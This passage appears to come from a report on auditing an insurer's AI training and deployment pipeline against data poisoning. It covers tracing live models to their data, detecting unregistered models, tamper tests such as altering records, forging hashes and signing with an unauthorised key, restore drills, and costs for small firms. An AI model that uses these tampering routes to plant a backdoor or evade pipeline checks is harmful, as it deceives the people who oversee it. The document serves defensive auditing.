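| Test | Evidence that suffices | What paperwork can hide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trace the live model to its sources | Files on the live server, and training records the assessor picked, lead back to the original deliveries | The documented release is not the one in service, or staff wrote its history last week |
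| Trace one delivery to every model | The staff's list agrees with computing bills and storage logs | Models that nobody registered |
| Replace a file in a test copy | Training stops before the first weight update, and someone outside the model team gets an alert | Signatures that no program checks |
| Watch a timed restore | A release the assessor picked is working by the deadline | Backups that copy correctly but won't run |

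The assessor should first hash the files loaded on the server that answers real requests, using a program the insurer didn't supply, and check whether the result appears in the signed release records. The test starts at the server because the release register shows only which model is recorded as live, and a different one may be running.

The assessor then picks 59 training records at random, and the staff trace each one to the delivery it came in. If 5% of all the records were untraceable, the chance of 59 successes in a row would be

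0.95^59 ≈ 0.048

If all 59 sampled records trace back to a delivery, the assessor can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the records are untraceable. For a few of these deliveries, the assessor should ask the supplier for the hash of its own copy, which the insurer can't edit. To rule out a log written for the visit, the assessor compares it with a hash that an outside party has held since before the visit was announced.

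For the second test, the assessor names a delivery and the staff list every dataset version, release, smaller model and synthetic dataset that depends on it. The lineage records can't reveal a model that is missing from them, so the assessor needs evidence kept by someone outside the model team, such as the computing bill. The seven runs from week 10 to week 16 should account for 280 GPU-hours. If the bill shows 330 and staff can explain only 20 of the extra hours as tests, somebody may have used the other 30 to train a model that isn't on the list. Storage logs can show which accounts copied the delivery or a release. A model trained on someone's own computer could still go unnoticed.

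The third test needs more care than it seems to. The assessor should first confirm that the unaltered test copy trains normally, since a pipeline that never runs would appear to stop every attack. The replacement files must also be in the correct format, because a program may crash on a damaged file without having checked anything. The assessor then makes one change at a time:

1. Alter one training record after approval.
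2. Alter a record and replace its stored hash with one that matches.
3. Sign the altered dataset with a valid key belonging to someone who has no authority to approve data.
4. Replace the parent model with an older, genuine release.
5. Edit the chat template.

The pipeline should block training after each change. If it catches only the first change, it compares hashes but ignores signatures. If it catches the first two but accepts the third, it checks the signature but not who signed. A log entry recording that verification passed is not enough, because a faulty script could have written it, as happened at Bashi AI. The assessor should also compare the test copy's code and settings with production, in case staff switched on a check just for the visit.

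In the fourth test, the assessor chooses the release to restore and when the drill starts. The drill should be timed from its announcement, because a written report of an earlier drill may leave out delays, such as two hours spent looking for a password. A backup program's completion message shows only that it copied some files, so the assessor should apply the drill's own checks to the restored model. The assessor should also ask staff to load the training data for one later week, since a replay is impossible without it.

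An assessor can't run most of these tests on a downloaded base model, and the buyer has little evidence about it beyond what the developer discloses.

### Compliance without security

The insurer could have passed all four tests in week 12 even with a backdoor in its live model, because none of them checks whether an accepted delivery was clean.

An assessor also has to examine how well the insurer catches bad data before accepting it. The useful evidence is the data filter's results on planted records, measured against thresholds the insurer set beforehand, and the results of the insurer's last poisoning drill. If the insurer passes both tests, its model would be harder to poison and faster to recover, but the current model may already be poisoned.

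Critics object that any list of required controls turns into box-ticking, in which companies produce whatever the assessor asks to see and spend their security budget on documents. The bills of materials that Erfan and colleagues generated lend some support to this view, since they met the formal requirements but often lacked details of the datasets. The phrase "where appropriate" in Article 15(5) also lets a company put its effort into explaining why a measure wasn't appropriate. An auditor whom the company chose and pays may hesitate to fail it.

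The objection is much stronger against documents than against tests that can fail. One way to tell whether a company really runs its tests is to ask for the failures. With the insurer's 20 planted records a week and a filter that catches 95% of them, the chance of a month without a single miss is

0.95^80 ≈ 1.7%

and for twelve weeks it is about 1 in 220,000. A spotless quarter would suggest that someone had stopped planting records, deleted the misses or planted only examples the filter already knew. The assessor should also ask what happened after each failed signature check and each missed deadline. If nobody fixed anything, the tests are a formality.

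Staff who learn what assessors look for can invent a few plausible failures, so a test that never changes stops being useful. Surprise visits and samples chosen on the day make such invention harder. It also helps if the assessor reports to the board or the supervisor rather than to the head of the model team. A bigger weakness in the case for assessments is that nobody appears to have measured whether companies that pass them suffer fewer successful poisonings.

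### The cost to small firms

Some controls take nearly as much money or staff at a small firm as at a large one. At a company the size of Bashi AI, a rule that different people must write, review and deploy each change would need all three engineers, and no change could be released while one of them was on holiday. Outside testers and a full poisoning drill are also expensive for a firm of that size.

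Other controls take less time and storage when a firm has less data. Reading 200 records from every delivery would take the insurer 22 hours a week, but it would take a firm with three suppliers less than two. Storage is cheap even for a model as large as the insurer's, because a year of weekly copies of its working weights and data takes up about 1 TB.

A small firm should probably start by keeping those copies where nobody can overwrite them. Next, it could have its import program hash and log each delivery, require a second person to approve new data, and practise restoring an old release once a year. These steps would let it find and undo most of the damage in a case like the insurer's. It can leave proofs of training and distributed ledgers to larger organisations.

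The law already makes some allowances for small firms. The AI Act gives small companies a simpler form of technical documentation and caps their fines at the lower of two limits, while larger companies face the higher one. DORA's requirements vary with a firm's size and risk, and the smallest insurers are exempt. The priority levels in the draft by Megas and colleagues could help a small firm decide what to do first, although NIST warns that the lowest level doesn't mean unimportant.

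Exempting small firms would be risky, because a small supplier can be the easiest way into a large company's model. But sending every supplier a long questionnaire wouldn't stop an intruder, and a supplier with 20 customers might have to fill in 20 different ones. The insurer is better placed to carry most of the cost, by sampling deliveries itself and giving suppliers a simple signing tool. It could then ask a small supplier only to sign every delivery and to phone as soon as it suspects that somebody has tampered with its records.
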